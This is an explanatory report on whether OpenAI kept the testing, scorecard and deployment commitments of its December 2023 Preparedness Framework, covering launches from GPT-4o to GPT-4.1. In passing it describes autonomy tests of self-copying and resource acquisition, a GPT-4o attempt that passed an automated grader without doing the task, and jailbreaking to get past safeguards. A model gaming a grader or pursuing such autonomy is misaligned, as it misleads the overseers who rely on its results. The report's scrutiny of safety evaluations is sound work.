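# Whether OpenAI kept the commitments in its December 2023 Preparedness Framework

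## What did OpenAI promise in December 2023, and how binding was the text?

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its most capable AI models for catastrophic dangers and deciding whether to release them. OpenAI published the first version, a 27-page document marked "beta" (the beta framework), on December 18, 2023. It applied until April 15, 2025, when OpenAI announced a second version in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The promises were in force despite the "beta" label. OpenAI wrote at launch that it was adopting the framework, and as late as February 2025 its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) described the framework's limits on deployment and development as current policy.

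OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) remarked on the day of publication that there had been much public alarm about such dangers but far less discussion of how to prevent them. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios that the field needed science. The framework therefore focused primarily on measuring risk, with rules attached to the measurements.

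### Risk categories and risk levels

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk. Cybersecurity covers help with computer attacks, and CBRN covers help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act on those beliefs. Model autonomy is a model's ability to carry out long tasks, acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without human direction.

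Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories, once before adding safeguards (pre-mitigation) and once after (post-mitigation). A high rating in any one category is enough to trigger the rules.

A model reaches the medium CBRN threshold if it gives existing experts meaningfully better help towards creating a known threat. It reaches high if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI reasoned that experts already have the knowledge, as well as a reputation, so helping them adds limited risk. Enabling beginners to create such weapons would, in its words, require "drastic action".

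OpenAI never set a score at which a model's rating changes from medium to high. It sketched some tests, such as comparing biologists who have only a search engine with biologists who also have GPT, but the results in the sketch are placeholders ("X%"). It called its own thresholds speculative. Two honest evaluators could therefore look at the same results and rate a model differently, and everything else in the framework depends on that rating.

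### The promises and their wording

The Preparedness team runs the evaluations and keeps the scorecard, a table of a model's risk levels. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), with members from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the decisions, with oversight from the board of directors. The framework also uses the terms fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a particular task, and effective compute, which is a measure of the computing power behind a model that also accounts for better algorithms.

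| Promise | Force of the wording | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a scorecard of risk levels by category, before and after mitigation | "Will" maintain it, "frequently updated"; no fixed interval | Yes, once OpenAI publishes it |
| Test "worst known case" versions, fine-tuned for a particular misuse and without safeguards | "Will" test these as well as base models | Only through OpenAI's own account of its methods |
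| Repeat the tests at every twofold rise in effective compute | "Would include" any rise above twofold, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No, without disclosure of compute and test dates |
| Deploy no model above medium after mitigation | Firm in the rule itself ("only"), an aim in another passage | Partly: the release is public, but OpenAI assigns the rating |
| Develop no model further if it is above high after mitigation | Firm ("we commit"), with an exception for safety-enhancing work | No, since the model may never leave the company |
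| Harden security by the time a model reaches high before mitigation | Firm on timing; OpenAI's Security team chooses and assesses the measures | Barely; details of security are mostly secret |
| Send monthly reports to the SAG, leadership and board | The SAG chair, leadership or the board can change the interval | No |
| Have independent third parties audit the evaluations and safeguards | "Will", at a cadence the SAG sets, or when leadership or the board asks | Only if OpenAI or the auditor discloses the audit |
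| Hold safety drills | The SAG "will call for" them; yearly is a recommended minimum | Only if OpenAI discloses them |
| Let the board reverse leadership's decisions | A right to intervene, with no duty to use it | Only if someone discloses a reversal |

OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish each update to the scorecard, or say when it would. Publication is the natural reading, because the scorecard is one of three sections of a public document and OpenAI said it would indicate its current assessments there. These omissions matter because the first scorecards came late. OpenAI also did not promise to publish the test results behind the ratings.

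The audit promise is even weaker. An audit could reproduce OpenAI's findings or merely review its methods, and the SAG decides how often audits happen, so there is no fixed date after which a missing audit would break the promise. In the framework's example scenarios, OpenAI added the condition that "qualified and effective auditors can be found".

OpenAI undertook to run evaluations before, during and after training, and again once safeguards were in place, but it did not explicitly promise to test the final version of every model. Suppose the Preparedness team tests a late checkpoint (a saved version from some point in training) and developers then train the model a little more before launch. The extra training would fall far short of the twofold rise in effective compute that triggers a new test. Only the vaguer duty to catch "any non-trivial capability change" would then require one,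 and OpenAI would judge what was trivial. The wording also allows a stricter reading, in which the deployment rule itself requires a score for each model as released, since "only" models at medium or below may be deployed.

The deployment rule doesn't cover use inside OpenAI, because a footnote defines deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". OpenAI also noted that restricting a model to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, so a model too dangerous for the public might still be rated medium and go to selected customers.

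The Preparedness Framework gave OpenAI's leadership the final decision on whatever the SAG recommended. Leadership also appointed the SAG's members and chair, after consulting the board, and could decide without the SAG, which OpenAI explicitly said had no power to "filibuster". The same procedure governed audits, drills and changes to the framework itself, so leadership could postpone an audit or change a threshold without breaking any rule, provided the board did not object. The framework named no outside enforcer and no penalty for a breach, and on paper only the board could hold leadership to the text.

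### A "high" persuasion rating, step by step

OpenAI illustrated the decision chain with a hypothetical model that has just finished training and is very persuasive. Persuasion counts as medium if the model's content is about as convincing as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, and high if it is as effective as what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", enough to affect elections dramatically.

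1. The Preparedness team raises the model's pre-mitigation persuasion rating to high in its monthly report and attaches the evidence.
2. The SAG chair accepts the evidence. That triggers two rules: no deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and security strong enough to stop the relevant thieves, who in this case would probably include foreign disinformation groups.
3. The Preparedness team consults other teams and draws up a set of safeguards. The SAG agrees, and its chair takes the case to leadership. All the documents go to the board at the same time.
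4. Leadership accepts both the rating and the plan. The board does not overrule it.
5. The Preparedness team keeps testing the model with and without safeguards. The pre-mitigation rating stays at high and the post-mitigation rating holds at medium for the rest of development.
6. A third-party audit, if OpenAI has requested one and can find a suitable auditor, confirms the result. OpenAI then clears the model for release.

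This scenario is a poor test of the design because everyone in it agrees. If leadership had rejected the high rating at step 4, only the board, not the SAG, could have blocked the release. OpenAI promised to send the board documentation without waiting for a request, so the board would have known about the decision. The public might not have, because none of the steps includes a public announcement.

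### First reactions

On the day the framework appeared, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched the tracking site AI Lab Watch a few months later, called it a good day for AI safety in *OpenAI preparedness framework*. He praised the board's powers as a rare commitment, since few AI companies had given their boards specific information or any specific power other than removing the chief executive. A day later he added that he had "mostly retracted" the praise. The structure still seemed good to him, but he now thought that the thresholds for high and critical risk were far too high, and that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category.

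He also had smaller complaints. OpenAI's deployment rule covered only external release, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy of its rival Anthropic counted internal use as deployment. Anthropic also designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the dangerous level, and OpenAI had no equivalent buffer. He also found it unclear what would happen if OpenAI had to share a model with Microsoft and Microsoft chose to deploy it.

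Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reached a similar verdict for different reasons in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The document exceeded his expectations, but he found it vague and thought its value depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. He worried that developers could adjust a model until it scored just below the threshold for high risk, so that it counted as medium while being nearly as dangerous as before. He also thought the development rule applied too late. A company that stops only when a model reaches critical has already built a critical-risk model, so he wanted the halt to come when further training threatened to produce one.

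He objected that nobody in the decision chain could say no. He would have given the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board a veto each. He compared the process to the Challenger space shuttle launch, which engineers could advise against but could not stop. OpenAI's design does let the board stop a release. Under his proposal, a release would need the consent of all four parties, while under the beta framework it goes ahead unless the board acts.

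SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies risk management, sent OpenAI detailed comments on the text. SaferAI's *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* found several improvements over Anthropic's policy, including testing at every twofold increase in effective compute instead of every fourfold one, safety drills, and the board's power to overrule the CEO. SaferAI also asked for lower thresholds, SAG members from outside the company, and publication of evaluation results where possible. Its sharpest criticism was that OpenAI's rules allowed further training of models rated up to high, such as the one in the CBRN example above, which could help an undergraduate make a bioweapon. SaferAI considered this unacceptable given the state of information security at the time.

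All three reviewers object to the thresholds OpenAI chose, but their objection doesn't affect whether OpenAI kept its commitments. The company could keep every promise in the table and still release a model that these reviewers thought dangerous.

### Grades for the document, and grades for the company

The *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* gives the clearest grade for the document itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the index in December 2024. Its panel of seven experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, graded six companies in six domains. In the "Safety Frameworks" domain, OpenAI received a D-, or 0.90 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic received a D+ (1.67) and Google DeepMind a D- (0.80). The three companies that had not yet published a framework each scored 0.35.

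For this domain, the panel looked at the risk categories, thresholds, evaluations, decision-making, safeguards and conditions for a pause. It also considered "adherence" and "assurance", but in the index these terms meant commitments to internal governance and outside oversight, so these criteria also assessed what the frameworks said. On the institute's scale, a D framework "might" protect society from unacceptable risk and a C framework probably would. Some reviewers said the OpenAI and DeepMind documents lacked the detail an outsider would need to judge their effectiveness, and several said that no company's framework could be trusted to report risk accurately without strong external review. The score is an average of expert opinions under a rough rubric, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.80 means less than how far every company fell below a C.

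The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* also judged the OpenAI and Anthropic documents against set criteria, but without letter grades. It considered both documents beneficial on net and worth encouraging, but underspecified and not conservative enough. It also argued that voluntary commitments by private companies cannot replace public policy.

Other well-known scores reflect the company's behaviour as well as the document. OpenAI's overall D+ (1.32) in the 2024 index also reflects factors such as lobbying and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. SaferAI's first company ratings, in October 2024, covered how companies probed their models for flaws, modelled threats and reduced risk. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that OpenAI was rated "weak". Anthropic scored highest,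 with a "moderate" 2.2 out of 5.

AI Lab Watch is even further from grading the December 2023 text. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) described a one-person, unfunded project that listed actions AI companies should take and evaluated the companies against the list. Stein-Perlman later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). The July 2025 edition (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gave OpenAI 17% overall, with 32% for sharing information about risks and zero for planning, but by then OpenAI had replaced the beta framework. The C+ for safety frameworks that OpenAI received in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is also a grade for its later documents.

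## Did OpenAI publish risk scorecards and keep to its deployment limit?

OpenAI published risk ratings by category for six of its seven main launches under the beta framework, but none for GPT-4.1. The ratings appeared in system cards, OpenAI's reports on a model's testing, limits and safeguards. Four sets came out on launch day and two came out late. Every published rating was medium or low, so the public record shows no breach of the rule against deploying a model rated above medium.

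| Model | Launch | Ratings by category | Delay | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days | Low | Low (biology only) | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 12, 2024 | Same day | None | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | Same day | None | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
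| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | Same day | None | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Same day | None | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – | – | – | – | – |

### The wait for the first scorecard

The only scorecard in the beta framework was a template filled in with invented ratings. Stein-Perlman pointed out at the time, in *OpenAI preparedness framework*, that OpenAI had not launched the real one. OpenAI does not appear to have published one in the next five months either, although GPT-4 was already on the market.

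On May 13, 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound. It stated that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category, without saying whether each of the four ratings was low or medium. In late July it added a "Risk Scorecard" section to the model's web page, with a single overall rating of medium both before and after mitigation. The section was dated May 8, but archived copies of the page show that it was not there on July 24. If OpenAI settled the rating on May 8, it had the rating at launch and waited more than ten weeks to publish it.

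Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI had promised a rating in each category but had published one only for the model as a whole. He suspected that the company had never decided whether GPT-4o was low or medium in some categories, though his objection did not depend on that. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for implementing the framework without admitting that it had fallen short. He thought it would probably have been fine for OpenAI to say that it was behind schedule and explain its plan. He was right about the category ratings, but his case on timing was weaker because OpenAI had set no deadline.

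Five days after Stein-Perlman's complaint, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gave the four ratings and the test results behind them. He welcomed it as the scorecard OpenAI had promised, though he thought it gave little detail about the evaluations. It lacked the template's row for "unknown unknowns", a row he had never thought made sense.

Most of the card concerns GPT-4o's voice features, which outside experts were still testing in late June. That testing may explain why the card took so long, but it is a weak reason for withholding the ratings. OpenAI based the ratings mainly on the model's text abilities, which it had released in May after reportedly spending a week on safety tests.

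### The evidence behind GPT-4o's ratings

To assess cybersecurity risk, OpenAI gave GPT-4o 172 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The model had standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each task. It solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 1% of the professional ones. It often started with a reasonable strategy but failed to change it when it didn't work.

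The autonomy tests included loading an open-source language model onto a cloud server and building software that could be used for fraud. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials of the tasks meant to measure whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources. It completed individual steps, such as creating login keys, but spent much of its time on simple mistakes. A few attempts passed the automated grader, but OpenAI checked them by hand and found that the model had not done the underlying task. In one case, GPT-4o had started a web server as instructed but had not run the required language model behind it.

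These results support a low rating for autonomy, but a model could also reach medium under an easier criterion, by completing well-specified coding tasks in a small or artificial code repository with basic supporting software. GPT-4o solved 19% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that a model must fix by editing code. OpenAI evidently considered this insufficient, though the framework specified no passing score.

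To test for biological threats, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. The questions covered all the main stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release. OpenAI concluded that the risk was low. It reported no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests for GPT-4o, so the published evidence covered only part of the CBRN category.

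Persuasion was the only category that reached medium. OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI material was more persuasive in three of twelve cases, but not overall. OpenAI called the rating "borderline" because this result put the model's text just above the threshold for medium, which it had set in advance.

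OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as low risk for persuasion after a study with more than 3,800 participants. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips, and AI conversations 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, almost none of the AI's effect remained. The framework's medium level requires persuasiveness "comparable" to typical human content, and it is debatable whether 78% is comparable. A medium rating would not have affected the release, since the framework allowed OpenAI to deploy models rated medium.

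### The reasoning models

OpenAI's next releases were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It published system cards on launch day for o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024 and for o1 in December. OpenAI raised its CBRN rating to medium for all three models. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which closely matches the framework's definition of medium. The company judged that o1 could not enable novices to do this, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. It ran these tests on a near-final version of o1, not the one it released.

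The cybersecurity rating stayed at low even though scores rose sharply from GPT-4o's. With twelve attempts per task, o1 solved 46% of the high-school hacking tasks, 13% of the college-level tasks and 13% of the professional ones, while o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%. GPT-4o had fewer attempts and fewer rounds with its tools, which may explain some of the gain. The framework defined medium by real-world effect, such as saving attackers more than half their time on important steps of an operation. Contest scores don't directly measure that effect, so outsiders could not check the rating from the published scores.

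The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, published on January 31, 2025, rated o3-mini medium for autonomy because it was better at coding and research engineering (OpenAI, 2025). It was the first model to reach that level. It still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, an ability required for a high rating.

For both o1 and o3-mini, the SAG set the ratings after mitigation equal to those before it, "to err on the side of caution". In December 2023, OpenAI had expected safeguards to usually lower a model's risk, and its template showed persuasion falling from medium to low. Giving safeguards no credit made the deployment limit stricter in practice, because a model had to rate medium or below without them. It also meant that the public could not tell from the ratings after mitigation how well the safeguards worked.

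The test results behind the ratings were more informative. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper from the research nonprofit FAR AI, compared companies' safety reports and found OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent. OpenAI gave results for dangerous abilities both before and after mitigation. Anthropic reported only on versions of its models that seldom refused requests, and Google reported only on Gemini 1.5 with safeguards in place. Meta's statement about Llama 3.1 was vague, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

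FAR AI argued that companies need to publish test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what someone could get from a model by stealing or jailbreaking it, while tests with safeguards show whether it refuses dangerous requests. FAR AI illustrated this with a small experiment on chemical weapons. GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge, each answering 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When FAR AI rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. FAR AI presented the experiment as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation, but a rating after mitigation could have captured this kind of difference.

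### Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025, two days after o3-mini. It ran on an early version of o3, a more powerful model that OpenAI had not yet released. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI said the model was medium risk and promised to publish a system card later.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said he was sad that there was no card or even a brief discussion of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Mowshowitz, who quoted him in *We're in Deep Research*, thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of OpenAI's other promises, made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety information with significant new models. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), which used Google as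 its main example, later cited the late card as one sign that AI companies were backsliding on safety promises.

OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on February 25. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI began offering the tool to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan that day. OpenAI wrote that it had completed its safety testing, framework evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then tested selected risks further before the wider release. Selling a product to Pro subscribers plainly counts as deployment under the framework, although a limited launch can be a sensible precaution.

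Deep Research was the first model that OpenAI rated medium for cybersecurity. Because of the delay, customers could use it for 23 days while every cybersecurity rating OpenAI had published was still low. This did not break an explicit promise, but the public scorecard was out of date during that time.

### GPT-4.1 and the "frontier" exemption

OpenAI began selling GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, the day before it replaced the beta framework. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported that the model had no system card. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not release a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", meaning that it did not advance the limits of what AI could do.

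The deployment rule in the beta framework covers "models", not just frontier models, so on the stricter reading GPT-4.1 needed a score too. OpenAI may have scored it privately, in which case it could have kept the rule, but the public would have no way to check.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The framework covered catastrophic risks from "increasingly powerful models", and the scorecard was meant to track the company's current level of risk. OpenAI had already rated Deep Research medium in all four categories. If GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than Deep Research, its release did not change the scorecard.

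But less than seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had not treated non-frontier status as a reason to skip the card for GPT-4.5. In the *OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and that it did worse than o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most of the framework's tests, but still published ratings in all four categories.

A rating for GPT-4.1 would also have been useful because the model might have been medium for autonomy, while GPT-4.5 was low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 49.3% for o3-mini and 38.0% for GPT-4.5. OpenAI had cited performance on this benchmark when it rated Deep Research medium for autonomy, and o3-mini had reached medium partly through better coding. The evidence is mixed, since o3-mini beat GPT-4.1 on another coding benchmark and, by a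 wide margin, in mathematics. A medium rating would still have permitted the launch. But OpenAI was about to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 in its developer service, so developers would be moving from a model with published ratings to one without any.

OpenAI defended the decision again in May, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Windows Central's *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to GPT-4.1* (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model added no new ways of interacting with it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". This is a sensible argument that GPT-4.1 added little danger, but it is a less convincing explanation for the missing card, because OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1.

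The 2025 framework brought the written policy closer to what OpenAI had just done with GPT-4.1. When OpenAI announced the framework, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", but GPT-4.1 had come out the day before, so the promise did not cover it. Under the beta framework, OpenAI departed from its own practice and left outsiders unable to check whether GPT-4.1 met the deployment rule. Whether it also broke a commitment in that framework depends on whether the scorecard was supposed to cover every model or only the company's overall level of risk.

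### Why the deployment limit never stopped a launch

On the published evidence, OpenAI kept to its deployment limit. The limit would have constrained OpenAI only if a model had reached high risk, and OpenAI published no high rating while the beta framework was in force. It never had to delay a release until safeguards lowered a model's risk to medium, or show that safeguards could do so.

Deep Research came closest to a high rating. Several biology tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which was the threshold for that rating. OpenAI expected its models to cross it soon. It reported a wider margin in cybersecurity. No model it tested there reached high, even when it counted hacking tasks for which the model might have found help online.

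The framework required OpenAI to harden security as soon as it expected a high rating, so the biology forecast triggered that duty. OpenAI could keep selling Deep Research, which was still rated medium, and said it was increasing its investment in safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the security work would have been ready in time.

OpenAI first gave a model a high classification in July 2025, three months after it replaced the beta framework. As a precaution, it classified ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as high for biological and chemical risk.

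## Did OpenAI test its models in the way it had promised?

OpenAI tested its models for the risks it had named, but there is no public evidence that it kept two of its main promises about testing. It never reported fine-tuning o1 or o3-mini for dangerous tasks to find out the worst they could do, and it never published a third-party audit. It also hurried GPT-4o's tests and based o1's rating on a version it did not release, although the beta framework did not clearly forbid either. These gaps matter because every risk rating OpenAI published allowed the model to launch, and a weak test is more likely to produce a low rating than a high one.

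### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The Post also reported that some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new procedure, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

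A member of the Preparedness team gave a more favourable account. He had seen that time would be tight and had raised the problem in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs in the weeks before launch and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the SAG that time to analyse the results would be limited.

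He said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

The beta framework set no minimum time for testing, so the short week did not break an explicit promise. The fallback plan was a safeguard, because it gave OpenAI something else to launch if the new version did badly. The warning to the SAG is more worrying, because it made the group rush its review of the evidence the first time OpenAI applied the framework to a major launch. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and its low scores suggest they were right. A model closer to the high threshold would have needed more time for follow-up tests.

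### The *Financial Times* report

Nine months later, OpenAI seemed to be allowing less time for testing. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025; copied on Bernie Goldbach's blog as *Need Longer AI Testing Time*), Cristina Criddle, who cited eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now had days to test new models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas GPT-4 testers had six months before its launch in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing.

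OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Automation could account for much of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It does less to speed up open-ended work by human experts, such as the testing that took two months to uncover GPT-4's abilities.

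The report is weaker evidence about the beta framework than it first appears, because OpenAI released o3 a few days after the article came out, as the first model under the 2025 framework. The hurried tests took place while the beta framework still applied, but OpenAI made the launch decision under the new one. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that when the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework, which did not address the tests OpenAI had already run.

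### The o1 that OpenAI tested and the o1 it released

When OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, its system card showed the model doing worse than o1-preview on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that some of the tests had used an earlier checkpoint, and that the released model was better. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz strongly objected that OpenAI had tested a weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and then released a stronger one. He asked OpenAI on December 11 which results applied to the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive reply.

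OpenAI had disclosed on launch day that the model it tested as o1 was "a near-final, post-mitigation model", but only in one sentence of the original card's section on framework tests. The card did not list the checkpoints or explain how they differed. OpenAI added that information to the web version on December 19, two weeks after the launch. It had run the framework tests and the external red teaming on the near-final checkpoint, and its routine safety tests, such as whether the model refused harmful requests, on the released version. Mowshowitz was therefore right that the results behind the risk ratings did not describe the released o1, but wrong to think that this was true of almost all the company's own results.

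In its defence, OpenAI said that the later changes were incremental. It said the base model was the same and the extra training had only made o1 better at following instructions and formats, so it decided that the earlier results still applied. It later told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched.

This defence is weaker for cybersecurity. In the same card, OpenAI said that o1 scored worse than o1-preview on hacking tests largely because o1-preview followed instructions better. Instruction-following was one of the two things OpenAI improved after the tests, so the released o1 might well have scored higher. The public cannot tell how much higher, or whether the low rating for cybersecurity would have changed.

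Late training can change a model's test scores. For o1-preview, an earlier release, a near-final version scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and the final version scored 81%.

The beta framework did not explicitly require OpenAI to test the exact version it released, so relying on a near-final checkpoint was not a clear breach. But testing the released model was feasible. OpenAI ran most of its January 2025 tests of o3-mini on the released version, according to its *o3-mini System Card*.

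### Testing for the worst case

The promise about fine-tuning was much more explicit: OpenAI had undertaken to test versions of its models tailored to each kind of misuse.

Developers can prepare a model for such a test in two ways. They can train it not to refuse, which reveals the abilities it already has. They can also give it extra training in a dangerous skill, for instance by assembling specialised virology data for it to train on. This second method, called task-specific fine-tuning, can reveal abilities that a model trained only not to refuse lacks.

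The research version of GPT-4o that OpenAI used in its biology tests is an example of the first method. In the o1 card, OpenAI lists "custom model training" among the techniques it used where relevant, but doesn't say what the training was for. The pre-mitigation o1 that OpenAI tested lacked the public model's extra safety training, so it too was less likely to refuse but no more skilled. OpenAI acknowledged that more fine-tuning could bring out further abilities and that its results were a "lower bound" on the risk. Mowshowitz replied that deciding whether a model is safe to release requires an upper bound.

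In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that only OpenAI had committed to the stronger method of testing task-specific versions. He called this vision "truly laudable", but could not establish from companies' public reports that OpenAI was following through. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model for specific tasks and had never published how o1 or o3-mini would score if fine-tuned too. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified the older model as GPT-4o. The o3-mini card gives the fine-tuned GPT-4o's result on one biological task.

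One reader told Adler that nobody can test the most capable version of a model before release, because users keep finding better ways to build software around it. Adler agreed that this software matters, but pointed out that companies sometimes already have specialised versions of their models in-house and don't seem to test those either. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when his team started this kind of testing in 2022, everyone agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually.

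OpenAI replied that there is no agreed method for fine-tuning, that it had done the best it could, and that its reports were open about the methods it used. The work is expensive because it takes outside experts, purpose-built data, engineers and computing power. But OpenAI made the promise before there was an agreed method, and its reports do not give results for fine-tuned versions of its newer models. It may have run such tests privately, but the public evidence shows that it kept this promise only for one older model and one kind of task.

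OpenAI later showed that it could do more. After replacing the beta framework, it tested whether a malicious actor could fine-tune its model gpt-oss-120b to reach the high threshold. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method.

### How a "high" could become a "medium"

These choices mattered in the biology tests of o1-preview in September 2024 because a high CBRN rating would have blocked the release until OpenAI added further safeguards. OpenAI rated the model medium, based on its claim that the model could not meaningfully help novices.

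Luca Righetti examined the evidence for this claim in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory were developing a study in a real laboratory, but OpenAI released o1-preview before the study was finished. OpenAI relied on three sets of multiple-choice questions for evidence about laboratory skills. Righetti argued that these questions would support OpenAI's claim only if they were clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and o1-preview clearly failed them.

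| Test | What it involves | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding what is wrong with basic laboratory procedures | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | About 79%, using Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Obscure practical details relevant to biological threats | 69.1% near-final | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios | Predicting the results of multi-step DNA experiments | 39.4% near-final | About 60%, using specialist software |

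On ProtocolQA, the near-final version of the model scored below experts and the final version slightly above them, so the checkpoint matters here too. OpenAI did not mention the experts' score, although the paper that introduced the test had reported it.

The second result, 69%, is hard to interpret without a human score, because difficult multiple-choice tests often contain bad questions. In one widely used benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If this test had similar problems, a score of 69% might already have matched the experts.

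The experts clearly outperformed o1-preview only on Cloning Scenarios. But they could use DNA software and break each problem into parts, while o1-preview had to answer in one go without the software. Better elicitation, meaning more effort to get a model's best performance, might have narrowed the gap, but the evidence is mixed. When the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gave o1-preview and other models such tools, the models did better on another biology task but not clearly better on this one.

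Righetti also pointed out that a model's score when working alone may be a poor measure of how much it helps a person. In an earlier OpenAI study, novices scored 20–30% on long biology questions using only the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on what seems to be the same kind of test, though it may have changed the questions or the marking.

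The beta framework sketched a more direct test. Undergraduates with some biology coursework would try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, some with only a search engine and others with GPT as well. OpenAI had labelled the sketch illustrative, so it was not obliged to run the test, but such a test matches the definition of "high" risk much more closely than multiple-choice questions do.

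Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview was high risk, and that OpenAI might not be able to either. He respected the Preparedness team for publishing enough to make his criticism possible. The beta framework did not specify what rating to give when tests were inconclusive, and OpenAI chose one that allowed the release.

### Outside testers

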